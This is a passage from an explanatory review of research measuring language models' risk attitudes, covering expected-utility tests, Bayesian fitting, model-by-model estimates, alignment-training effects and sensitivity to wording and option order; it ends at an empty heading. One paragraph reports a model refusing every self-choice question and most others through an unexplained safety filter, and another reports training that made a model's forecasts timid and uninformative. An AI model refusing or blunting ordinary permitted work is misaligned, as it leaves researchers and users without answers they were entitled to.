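An experimenter can test expected utility without first choosing a curve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of described outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which they preferred. Each model had to answer with one letter, and the researchers combined the answers from both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, assuming that it varies at random around a mean μ with a variance v. The probability of preferring x to y is

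P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(v_x + v_y)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.

In the lottery test, the researchers treated a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, as one more outcome and fitted its utility from the model's choices. Under expected utility, the fitted value should equal the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. The average gap between the fitted and expected values was smaller for models that scored higher on a general knowledge test. The same was true for implicit lotteries, such as a party winning an election, where the model had to supply the probabilities of the individual candidates itself. For implicit lotteries, the correlation between the gap and the test score was about −0.68.

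The test checks whether one set of utilities explains choices among both sure outcomes and lotteries. It does not measure risk aversion in money, since a chooser with r = 0.4 and one with r = 0 can both follow expected utility. Bob would fail, because he values the coin flip at 10% of the prize.

But whether a chooser passes the test also depends on how its noise works. Suppose a chooser follows expected utility with r = 0.2, and its noise has the same size in tokens at every payoff. The utilities fitted to its choices between sure amounts would then rise in a straight line with the number of tokens. The fitted utility of the 20-token gamble would be 8.41 and the average for its two payoffs would be 10, so the chooser would fail the test even though it follows the theory exactly. The shrinking gap is therefore evidence for expected utility only if the noise has roughly the same size in utility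 at every payoff.

### Preferences with gaps

Expected utility theory also assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent. A chooser with incomplete preferences is neither for some pairs. Such a chooser can be described by a set of curves instead of one. Suppose the set contains every r from 0 to 0.4, and the chooser has a preference only when all the curves agree. It prefers the 20-token gamble to a sure 6 tokens and prefers a sure 11 to the gamble. If the sure amount is between 6.30 and 10 tokens, it has no preference.

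*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) discusses what happens when researchers force people to choose between incomparable answers from a language model. A person may then choose at random and so sometimes reverse an earlier choice, which looks like imperfect rationality even if their real preferences contain no mistake. The same applies to a language model that has to answer A or B.

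If the chooser in the example picks at random when the sure amount is from 7 to 10 tokens, and an experimenter takes 50 draws at each sure amount from 5 to 15, the best-fitting certainty equivalent will be about 8.5 tokens. The posterior for r will run from about 0.16 to 0.22. That interval is much narrower than the true set of 0 to 0.4, and more draws will narrow it further.

Improving one option slightly can distinguish a gap from indifference. An indifferent chooser should then prefer the improved option, while a chooser with a gap may still have no preference. In the example, the system keeps choosing the gamble half the time as the sure amount rises from 7 to 10 tokens, whereas the fitted curve predicts that this share will fall steadily.

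Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models gave more decisive and consistent answers, which they interpret as growing completeness. They also found that cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. But consistent answers to forced choices are weak evidence of completeness, because a model could choose by a fixed habit between options it cannot compare. Letting the model decline to choose would help, as long as it does not decline merely to avoid the question.

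### Comparing models and checking predictions

Bayes' rule can compare theories as well as values of r. The analyst computes the probability of all the answers under each theory, averaged over the prior for its parameters, then multiplies the ratio of these probabilities by the prior odds to get the posterior odds. Averaging penalises needless flexibility, because a theory that fits almost any answers gives each particular set a low probability. Suppose a model chooses between a sure 109 tokens and an even chance of 120 or 100, and takes the gamble in 18 of 50 independent draws. With the parameters fixed at their values in the earlier example, these answers are about 600,000 times as probable under probability weighting as under the power curve. This method only compares the theories the analyst has listed, and all of them may be bad.

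A posterior predictive check tests one theory on its own:

1. Draw a pair of values for r and σ from the posterior.
2. Simulate answers to every question in the test with those values.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and record a feature of each simulated dataset, such as the number of gambles at each sure amount.
4. Compare the simulated numbers with the real one.

For the coin-flipper with σ fixed at 1, nearly every simulation would show it choosing the gamble over a sure 3 tokens 49 or 50 times out of 50, while the real data would show about 25. For the chooser with incomplete preferences, the fitted curve predicts that it chooses the gamble over a sure 7 tokens about 39 times, but the real number would again be about 25. The check therefore reveals both failures, even though both posteriors look precise.

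A theory's predictive accuracy should be compared with a ceiling, the highest accuracy that any theory could reach. An accuracy of 60% would be close to the best possible for a model with a ceiling of 62%, but poor for one with a ceiling of 95%. Richard's participants gave the same answer about 70% of the time when they saw a question twice, and he treats this as the ceiling for any theory of stable preferences. The true ceiling can be higher. For example, if a chooser gives the preferred answer to each question 82% of the time, two answers to the same question agree only about 70% of the time, but a theory that always predicts the preferred answer is right 82% of the time. With a language model, an experimenter can estimate the ceiling by asking each question repeatedly, finding the share of the most common answer, and averaging those shares over all the questions.

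When a theory fails these checks and no better one is available, the analyst can at least widen the posterior. Jewson reviews tempering, which raises the likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, 550 answers count as 55 and the interval becomes about three times as wide, but its centre barely moves if the prior is weak. He also describes sensitivity analysis, which repeats the estimate under other plausible theories. An r and a decision weight are not directly comparable, so the analyst has to compare the theories' predictions, such as the certainty equivalents of the same lotteries.

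## How risk-averse have language models turned out to be, and why?

In 2026, two research teams published large sets of estimates that seem to contradict each other. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve language models they tested were risk-averse, but Mikaelson and colleagues found that most of the newest models were close to risk-neutral. The teams tested mostly different models, offered different payoffs and collected the answers in different ways.

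### Twelve cautious investors

Buchanan and Foster's models chose between annual portfolios and answered with a single letter. Each portfolio had a stated expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. The researchers fitted a quadratic utility function to the choices. If μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, a portfolio's value is

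V = μ − β(σ² + μ²).

A positive β means risk aversion, and a β of zero means that only the expected return matters. All twelve estimates were positive. To show how large they are, the last column of the table gives the sure return that has the same value under the formula as a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%.

| Model | β | Equivalent sure return |
|---|---|---|
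| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 1% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | −1% |

The highest estimate, Ministral's, is nearly four times the lowest. Taken literally, it means that Ministral would accept a small certain loss rather than hold a portfolio that gains 10% on average. That is an extrapolation, since every portfolio in the test carried some risk. The quadratic formula also becomes implausible with an estimate this high. Its curve turns downwards at a return of 1/(2β), so Ministral would value a return of 60% less than one of 44%.

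β is related to r, the bend of the power curve, if the curve describes the investor's total wealth instead of the payoff of a single gamble. For modest returns, the utility of a percentage return x is then roughly x − (r/200)x², so β is about r/200. The twelve estimates correspond to an r between 0.6 and 2.3. Half of them are 0.004 or 0.005, close to the 0.005 of an investor with logarithmic utility, whose choices make a reinvested portfolio grow fastest in the long run. A model that had simply absorbed standard advice for long-term investors could therefore look risk-averse in this test.

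### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.6

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the 20-token gamble to fifteen OpenAI models from five generations. They varied the answer format, the order of the options and whether the model explained its answer, then averaged the certainty equivalents. Among the full-size models, the average rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which counts as risk-neutral in this test.

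The smaller models approached neutrality less steadily. The smallest, nano, fell from 8.97 tokens in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, while the middle size, mini, rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

Converting these figures into r lets us compare the models with people. GPT-4.1's 7.57 tokens correspond to an r of 0.29, close to the mean of 0.27 that Bland used to summarise Holt and Laury's low-stakes participants. GPT-5.6's 9.49 tokens correspond to an r of 0.07. On this gamble, OpenAI's models went from about average human caution to the risk neutrality that Holt and Laury found in about a quarter of people.

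The next table makes the same conversion for models from several companies, which Mikaelson and colleagues tested choosing for themselves and for a person.

| Model | For itself (tokens) | r | For a person (tokens) | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 0.07 | 9.50 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 0.07 | 9.48 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 0.07 | 9.10 | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 0.07 | 8.34 | 0.21 |
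| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 0.12 | 7.98 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 0.06 | 7.76 | 0.27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | −0.07 | 9.58 | 0.06 |

Kimi K3, Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 attribute roughly the right amount of caution to people, at least by Holt and Laury's low-stakes results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 choose for a person as though the person were risk-neutral, so they probably understate how cautious most people are. The two older models in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* overstated people's caution.

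Mikaelson and colleagues single out Claude Opus 5 as the risk-averse exception among the leading models, but its r of 0.12 in the token test falls within the range that Holt and Laury counted as neutral. Its reputation for caution comes mainly from thirteen more realistic scenarios, in six of which it was strongly risk-averse. Other models were more cautious than Opus 5 when the gambles were stated only as dollar amounts. In the largest and widest of these gambles, GLM-5.2's valuation was about a sixth of the way from the lower payoff to the higher one, while a risk-neutral chooser's would be halfway. The evidence that new models are close to neutral is therefore stronger for tokens than for money.

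### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models, since the studies roughly agree on the models they both tested. Both found GPT-4o clearly risk-averse. Averaged over the 21 tests that Mikaelson and colleagues used for their risk profiles, it valued gambles at 17% of the way from the lower payoff to the higher, the lowest figure among the older models. Qwen3 8B was the least risk-averse model in the portfolio study and indistinguishable from risk-neutral in Mikaelson and colleagues' study, although 15 of its 21 tests there gave unusable results.

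Whether the models used reasoning seems to matter less. Buchanan and Foster also tested four small models with reasoning, and β stayed positive in all of them, so none became risk-neutral. β fell in the two most cautious models, from 0.0114 to 0.0065 in Ministral and from 0.0091 to 0.0050 in Llama 3.1 8B, and rose in the other two, from 0.0079 to 0.0097 in Gemma 2 and from 0.0031 to 0.0039 in Qwen3 8B. None of the four is a recent frontier model, so this is weak evidence about how reasoning affects frontier models.

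Tests that use percentage returns and tests that use tokens can also give different results for the same chooser. Take an investor with $10,000 and logarithmic utility for total wealth. In the portfolio test, this investor has a β of about 0.005 and looks distinctly cautious. But the investor would value a coin flip for $20 at only about half a cent less than its expected value of $10, because $20 is a tiny part of their wealth. In a test that treats the prize as the chooser's entire wealth, the investor would therefore appear risk-neutral. Nobody knows whether language models treat returns and tokens this way, but if they did, the two results would not contradict each other.

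Models also seem to be more cautious when the question is about investing. In one of the realistic scenarios, the model has to choose a fund for teachers' pensions. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose more cautiously in this scenario, but in every other one they chose almost exactly as they did when a gamble was presented as bare numbers. Buchanan and Foster asked only about portfolios.

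Neither study covers the strongest models of December 2026. Mikaelson and colleagues did test Claude Opus 5.5, a successor to Opus 5, but left it out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every time it was choosing for itself and 69% of the time when choosing for a person, whereas Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. The researchers describe Opus 5.5 as more extremely risk-averse, but refusing to answer is different from choosing the sure amount. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, and in one scenario the refusal rate fell from 89% to 1% when the sure option came first. A posterior for this model would have to be based on the questions it answered, which may not be typical of the rest.

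### Calculating the expected value and acting on it

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are close to risk-neutral because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest. This would also explain why the models' answers vary so little, since the calculation gives the same result however the question is worded.

The first piece of evidence is that the question format affected how risk-averse early OpenAI models were. They were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt listed all eleven sure amounts together instead of one at a time, and when they had to explain their answer instead of only giving it. Both listing the amounts together and requiring an explanation make it easier to work out the expected value and compare it with the sure amount.

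The second piece of evidence comes from the reasons the models gave for their choices. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using the realistic scenarios and a version of the token test with money attached. They collected all 13,538 answers in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, and a sample of those in which it chose the higher. Two language models from other developers then classified the reasons, without being given the name of the model that wrote each answer. The researchers used a classification only if the two models' results agreed well beyond chance.

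Most of the older models could do the arithmetic. Apart from GPT-5.6, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, every model stated an expected value in at least 93% of the answers where it chose the option with the lower one. Arithmetic errors explained at most 5% of any model's choices of that option, except in the GLM family, where they explained up to 11%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 let the story outweigh the numbers more often than their successors did. In six of the seven families, all but GLM, the newer model chose the lower expected value less often.

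Among answers that followed the expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario was also higher for newer models in all seven families. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 35% to 93%.

The format results suggest that the early models sometimes failed to calculate, while the explanations show older models calculating correctly and then choosing something else. Both can be true, because a model that has to answer immediately can't write out a calculation. But neither explains all the caution in the portfolio study. Those prompts stated each portfolio's expected return, so the models had nothing to calculate, yet they still gave up some return for less risk.

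Mikaelson and colleagues also acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its choice. Its explanations are more useful for showing what it could work out. In the pension scenario, the risky fund had even chances of returning 12% or 2% a year. Opus 5 wrote that this fund had a higher expected return, 7% against a sure 6%, and a higher geometric mean, about 6.9%. It still chose the sure 6%, and the main reason it gave was that a shortfall would hurt people who could not easily replan their retirement.

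Some models replaced the simple average with a calculation better suited to investment. GPT-5.6, for example, worked out the pension fund's expected value after ten years of compounding:

0.5 × 1.12¹⁰ + 0.5 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 2.16.

The researchers found 82 answers of this kind among those they examined, mostly from newer models. In 53 of them, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value. These models were following a rule, but the rule was not always to compare the two average payoffs in the prompt.

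### Does following a rule count as a risk attitude?

A chooser that always takes the higher expected value is clearly risk-neutral in one sense. It gives spread no weight, so its r is zero whatever produces its choices. But people measure a risk attitude to predict choices in new situations, and a rule may apply in only some of those situations. A chooser that valued every token equally would want the higher expected value even when it was hard to calculate, whereas a system that applies a formula to the numbers in a prompt may do something quite different when the formula gives no usable answer.

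In the St. Petersburg game, a fair coin is flipped until it first lands heads. The prize is $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, because the prize doubles as its probability halves. The expected value is therefore infinite, yet people typically offer only a small amount to play. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 language models for the most they would pay. Most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, and all had to reply with only a number.

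The models' answers resembled people's answers. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of the 28 models gave a finite amount, and the median was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which by their calculation reduces its expected value to $21. With this limit, 26 models bid in line with the expected value.

No sensible attitude to risk can explain both answers. Limiting the game only removes its largest prizes, so anyone who prefers more money to less should offer no more for the limited game than for the full one. Since at least half of the models had offered $10 or less for the full game, at least 12 of the 28 must have offered more for the limited one. They probably used the expected value when it was finite and offered what a person plausibly might when it was infinite.

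Adding one sentence about the player's money had a similar effect. When the prompt stated that the player had $100 or $10,000, 13 of the 28 models were willing to pay nearly all of it. In another version, the player had $10,000 and could play 100 times at a fixed fee per game. About half the models offered $100 a game, the most the player could afford for all 100 games. A model's $10 bid in the original game is therefore weak evidence of what it would pay when the prompt provides a limit to calculate with.

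Huang and colleagues conclude that a model can show caution that looks human without having the mechanism that makes people cautious. Their comparison with people is less secure because they relied on earlier research to judge what counts as human-like, instead of giving people the same prompts. The contradiction between the full and the limited game doesn't depend on that comparison. The game is also famous, so some models may have been repeating textbook answers, which would be another reason not to infer a risk attitude from a single bid.

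One way to look past the rule is to measure how dangerous a model thinks a situation is separately from how it responds. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) does this in three tasks, each with a matching experiment on people. In each task, the model or person first judges how risky a situation is and then acts, and their risk attitude is the relation between the judgement and the action. This method could reveal that two models act cautiously for different reasons, one because it sees more danger and the other because it tolerates less.

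Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, where the expected value is the midpoint between two payoffs. An experimenter could also add harder gambles, with five or six outcomes and awkward probabilities, and ask for immediate answers. If r stayed near zero, the model's risk neutrality would not depend on easy arithmetic. If r rose towards human levels, the posterior from the simple gambles would show only that the model calculates expected value when it can.

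### Alignment training

A competing explanation is that the training that makes models behave well also makes them cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 language models on five tasks, repeating each task 100 times. The models described their own attitude to risk in two tasks and chose an investment or a gamble in the other three. Each model was fairly consistent across tasks, but the models differed widely from each other. Those with higher ratings for safety or ethics tended to be more risk-averse.

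To test whether the training causes the caution, the researchers trained five models further on examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Mistral. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The effect persisted even when the researchers prompted the model to enjoy taking risks.

The most dramatic example is in an earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024). Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, mostly described itself as risk-neutral before the extra training, but 98% of its answers were risk-averse afterwards. The model also read earnings calls and scored how much each company would invest in future. Its average score fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the training. A forecast expresses a belief and involves no gamble, so this drop suggests that the training made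 the model's answers more timid or less informative in general, as well as more risk-averse.

The wording of one investment task is also ambiguous. The model has $10 and can bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount. If the winnings come on top of the returned stake, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser should bet everything. If the winnings include the stake, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser should bet nothing. The first reading is more natural, but a model that adopted the second would look extremely cautious even though it was only maximizing expected value.

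Ordinary instruction tuning may have a milder effect in the same direction. Huang and colleagues compared three Qwen models before and after it. The tuned versions offered less for the St. Petersburg game and its variants in 25 of 48 comparisons, and more in five. But the tuning did not make the models much more humanlike in other ways, since 30 of the 42 response patterns they classified stayed in the same category.

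Training for good behaviour evidently can make a model more cautious, but it does not always do so. Companies train all their commercial assistants to be helpful and harmless, yet some of the newest are very close to risk-neutral on simple gambles. Developers can also train a particular attitude to risk directly. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a β of 0.0091, towards targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On portfolio pairs that the model had not seen in training, they measured 0.00009 and 0.0046. Since a modest amount of further training can change β a hundredfold, a measurement applies only to the version of the model that was tested, and developers should repeat it after each update.

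### More human or less?

A third group reports a trend that seems to run the other way. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (January 2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues gave several families of language models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered questions about preferences more as people do, but often answered questions about beliefs rationally. The abstract of an earlier version described the answers about preferences as "increasingly irrational and human-like". Prompting the models to be rational reduced their biases.

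If risk attitudes followed that pattern, newer models should be more risk-averse, but Mikaelson and colleagues found most of them closer to neutral. Dates explain part of the difference, because the paper by Bini and colleagues is from January 2026 and could not include GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The trend may have reversed after the models it covers. The range of questions also differs. Bini and colleagues studied many kinds of preference, and a gamble with stated odds is unusually easy to treat as an arithmetic problem.

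*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two results. It finds that language models' choices are consistent with maximising a utility and with sorting problems into categories, and that context shifts the choices in predictable ways. GPT-5.6 was neutral when gambling for tokens, which looks like an exercise in arithmetic, and cautious with a pension fund, which looks like a request for financial advice. The paper also warns that agreement between people's choices and a model's does not show that the same mechanism produced them. For example, GPT-4.1's r of 0.29 matches the human average but does not show that the model weighs risk as people do.

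## Do wording, option order and gain-or-loss framing change the answer?

GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when it gambled for tokens and cautious when it chose a fund for teachers' pensions. Different attitudes may suit these tasks. It would be harder to justify valuing the same 20-token gamble differently just because the prompt lists it first, or gives its odds as "5 in 10" instead of 50%.

All the theories of choice discussed so far value a lottery by its payoffs and their probabilities, so its wording doesn't appear in the utility function or the likelihood. A chooser who follows one of these theories should give the same answer for every description of the same lottery. If the answer changes with the description, the chooser can lose money. Suppose an AI agent values the gamble at 9.5 tokens when it comes first in the prompt and at 8.5 when it comes second. A trader could sell it the gamble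 for 9.4 tokens using the first order, buy it back for 8.6 using the second, and repeat, taking 0.8 tokens from the agent each time.

### When a change of wording carries information

Changing an answer when the wording changes is not always a mistake. In the classic study of framing, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Most people took the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, even though the outcomes are the same.

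*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites work by the psychologist David Mandel in which this effect largely disappeared after accounting for how people read the numbers. Someone may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option look better, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which makes that option look worse. People who read the sentences this way aren't contradicting themselves if they choose differently, because they are answering two different questions. The choice of words can also be evidence about the speaker. A doctor who mentions a 40% chance of failure rather than the 60% chance of success may be hinting that the patient should hesitate.

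Mikaelson and colleagues tried to rule out such inferences with two sets of changes to their 20-token prompt. The structural variants (37 according to the paper, but 31 in its appendix) reword the prompt without adding facts. They give the odds as decimals or frequencies, put the options in a table or a block of code, or rewrite the instructions in the style of a contract, a drill sergeant or a detective novel. The 31 semantic variants add something to the original prompt, usually one sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday."

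Some of these variants contain information relevant to the choice, so a model that changes its answer in response is not necessarily unstable. A few of the structural variants add that the goal is to maximise tokens, which comes close to telling the model to be risk-neutral. One added sentence states that the tokens have no use, which leaves the model no reason to prefer either option. Another states that the tokens determine the model's score on a leaderboard of AI models, where a system that cared only about coming first might sensibly gamble.

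### One gamble in dozens of wordings

The researchers also changed the order of the options, the response format, and whether the eleven sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. They tested four models, including xAI's Grok 4.6. For each kind of change, the table gives the difference in tokens between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5 |
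|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural variants | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.860 |
| Semantic variants | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.907 |
| Order of the options | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 |
| Sure amounts together or separate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.459 |
| Response format | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.431 |

Higher figures mean larger shifts, so Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models, although the paper's text calls it more stable than the others. For the structural and semantic variants, the researchers dropped the most variable fifth before taking the difference, so the most disruptive wordings may have had larger effects than the table shows.

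The zeros rule out only shifts of about a token or more, because GPT-5.6 Sol switches all at once between 9 and 10 tokens. A rewording that moved its certainty equivalent from 9.1 to 9.9 would not change any answers. The range from 9 to 10 tokens covers every r from 0 to 0.13.

For Opus 5, the shifts are much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Its 95% interval for the same gamble is 0.24 tokens wide, but reversing the order of the options moved the estimate by about four times that width, and showing the sure amounts together moved it by six times. A range of 1.46 tokens centred on 9.10 would correspond to values of r from about 0.02 to 0.20, so the same model could look either risk-neutral or mildly risk-averse.

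The order effect is the clearest sign of instability in Opus 5, because the order of two options gives no information about their value. Showing all the sure amounts together, from 5 to 15, does give some information, since a model might take the midpoint of 10 as a hint about what the gamble is worth.

Among OpenAI's models, the shifts mostly shrank with each generation, apart from an irregularity in the smaller versions of GPT-5.4. Within each generation, the larger models shifted less. This fits the idea that newer models calculate expected value.

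### Thresholds and open-ended scenarios

A model can also give steady answers without maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues reworded some realistic scenarios in which models had been risk-averse. In some scenarios, the gamble's low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. In the open-ended scenarios, the low outcome is just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, and the model has to judge how bad that would be.

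Rewording moved the certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 of the distance between the gamble's two payoffs in three open-ended scenarios, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 in three scenarios with a threshold. On the 20-token gamble, shifts of that size would be 3.0 to 4.8 tokens for the open-ended scenarios and 0.2 to 1.2 tokens for those with a threshold. Before any rewording, the models were about equally far from expected value in both kinds of scenario.

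The researchers tentatively suggest that a threshold leaves only one defensible rule, never to risk crossing it, and that a model can apply this rule however the prompt is worded. In an open-ended scenario, the model has to choose each time between maximising the quantity and showing restraint, and small cues can change its choice. In some of these scenarios, including one about agricultural policy, most of the shift came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity. A model that changes its answer after that addition is following an instruction on the question the scenario had left open.

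Consistent caution near a threshold is weak evidence about a model's attitude to risk. If a bank fails when its capital falls too low, even a risk-neutral chooser who accounted for the cost of failure might take the safe option. Fitting a power curve to the stated amounts alone would then give a high, very stable r that reflected the bank's position more than the model's attitude.

### Identical options and a useless third one

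Older models respond to position much more strongly than Opus 5 does. Buchanan and Foster paired each of their 170 portfolios with itself, so that options A and B were identical, and checked whether each model split its answers evenly. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with an average of 58% of the probability on the more likely letter, followed by Gemma 2 with 60% and Llama 3.1 70B with 87%. The other nine models put more than 95% on one letter. Six of the seven open-weight models put more probability on the first option, with Gemma 4 the exception.

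Buchanan and Foster argue that this bias has no economic cost, because the client gets the same portfolio either way and the models rely on position only when the options are identical or nearly so. If they are right, being listed first does not add a fixed bonus to a portfolio's appeal. For Qwen3 8B, a fixed bonus large enough to explain the results would equal about 16 percentage points of expected return. Expected returns in the test ranged only from 2% to 18%, so with that bonus the model would have picked the first portfolio almost regardless of what it offered. An experimenter therefore can't measure the bias on identical options and subtract it from the answers to every other question. It is safer to ask each question in both orders, as Buchanan and Foster did for their estimates of risk aversion.

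Adding a clearly worse third portfolio also changed the odds between the original two. Based on the average scores, the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemma 4.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position explains both failures, since Gemma 4 and Qwen3 14B did badly on both tests. But across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put almost all its probability on one letter when the options were identical, but adding the useless third option changed its odds by a factor of only 1.5.

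### Why small effects matter near indifference

Changing the odds by a factor of 15 often makes no difference to the choice. A model that prefers one portfolio by 1,000 to 1 still prefers it by about 67 to 1 after the odds are divided by 15. If it prefers that portfolio by only 3 to 2, the same change leaves odds of 1 to 10, and it will usually pick the other one. Such effects change the strength of a preference more often than its direction, and Buchanan and Foster note that the instability becomes visible only when the model is nearly indifferent between the options.

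The same thing happens with the 20-token gamble. Suppose the chooser with r = 0.2 and choice noise of 1 token values whichever option comes first at half a token more than usual. The gamble's value relative to the sure amount is then 1 token higher when the gamble comes first than when it comes second.

| Sure amount (tokens) | Chance of gambling, gamble first | Chance of gambling, sure amount first |
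|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 95% | 87% |
| 8 | 71% | 48% |
| 12 | 4% | 2% |

The order of the options hardly matters when the sure amount is 3 or 12 tokens, but at 8 tokens it changes which answer is more common. A posterior gets most of its information from questions like the 8-token one, and an adaptive method such as DOSE would select them.

With 550 answers all collected in one order, the posterior for r would centre on about 0.14 if the gamble came first and on 0.25 if the sure amount came first. Each 95% interval would be about 0.06 wide, so the two would not overlap. Adding easy questions would barely move either estimate back towards 0.2.

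### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models with 360 people in the United States, using three pairs of gambles. One pair offers an 80% chance of 5,000 or a sure 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, the kind of explanation they asked for, and whether the payoffs were gains or losses, and put each question to each model ten times.

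The models fell into two groups, reasoning models (such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and conversational models (such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5). Among the commercial models, the reasoning group's choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a chooser that always takes the higher expected value, while the conversational group's correlations were below 0.5. Option order barely affected the reasoning models but strongly influenced the conversational ones.

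Training in mathematical reasoning seems to be the main cause of the difference between conversational and reasoning models. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B behaves like a conversational model, while the version trained for mathematics behaves like a reasoning model. Ge and colleagues found the same split between versions of Qwen3 30B and of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The split remained after small changes to the opening words of the prompt.

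Asking for an explanation also affected the answers. Most conversational models came closer to maximising expected value when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but often moved away again when they had to give a mathematical one. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest when it gave no explanation. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed.

The researchers also report that conversational models are much more sensitive to gains and losses, but their measure doesn't isolate framing. Winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, so choosing differently between them is not a framing effect in the strict sense. The measure also counts a model as consistent if its choice reverses when the gains become losses. A chooser that is equally risk-averse throughout takes a sure gain of 3,500 over an 80% chance of winning 5,000, and accepts a sure loss of 3,500 to avoid an 80% chance of losing 5,000.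 It gets the worst possible score on that pair. A chooser that takes the sure gain but gambles to avoid the sure loss, as Kahneman and Tversky found people tend to do, gets a perfect score. This may be why the people in the experiment looked less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers.

Losses also make it harder to estimate the curve. When every payoff is a loss, an experimenter cannot tell from the answers whether the respondent strongly dislikes losses or chooses precisely. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the human answers. Both had the same average squared error, but the bend of the curve corresponds to r = 0.13 in one and r = 0.96 in the other. Fitting only one version would hide this uncertainty.

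### Described odds and experienced odds

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. To test this in language models, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. All the commercial models moved away from maximising expected value and towards the human answers. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved more, and the conversational models moved a long way. Most of the open reasoning models did too, so training a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will treat both formats alike. Human participants moved in the other direction, closer to maximising expected value.

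Some of this gap is reasonable, because a list of payoffs contains less information than the stated odds. About one in five lists of 20 payoffs from an 80% chance of 5,000 would average 3,500 or less, and anyone who saw only such a list would have little reason to gamble. With 100 payoffs, only about one list in a hundred would average that little. The commercial conversational models were closer to maximising expected value with the longer lists. But both groups of models saw the same lists, so missing information can't explain why conversational models reacted so much more strongly.

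### The same probability as success or failure

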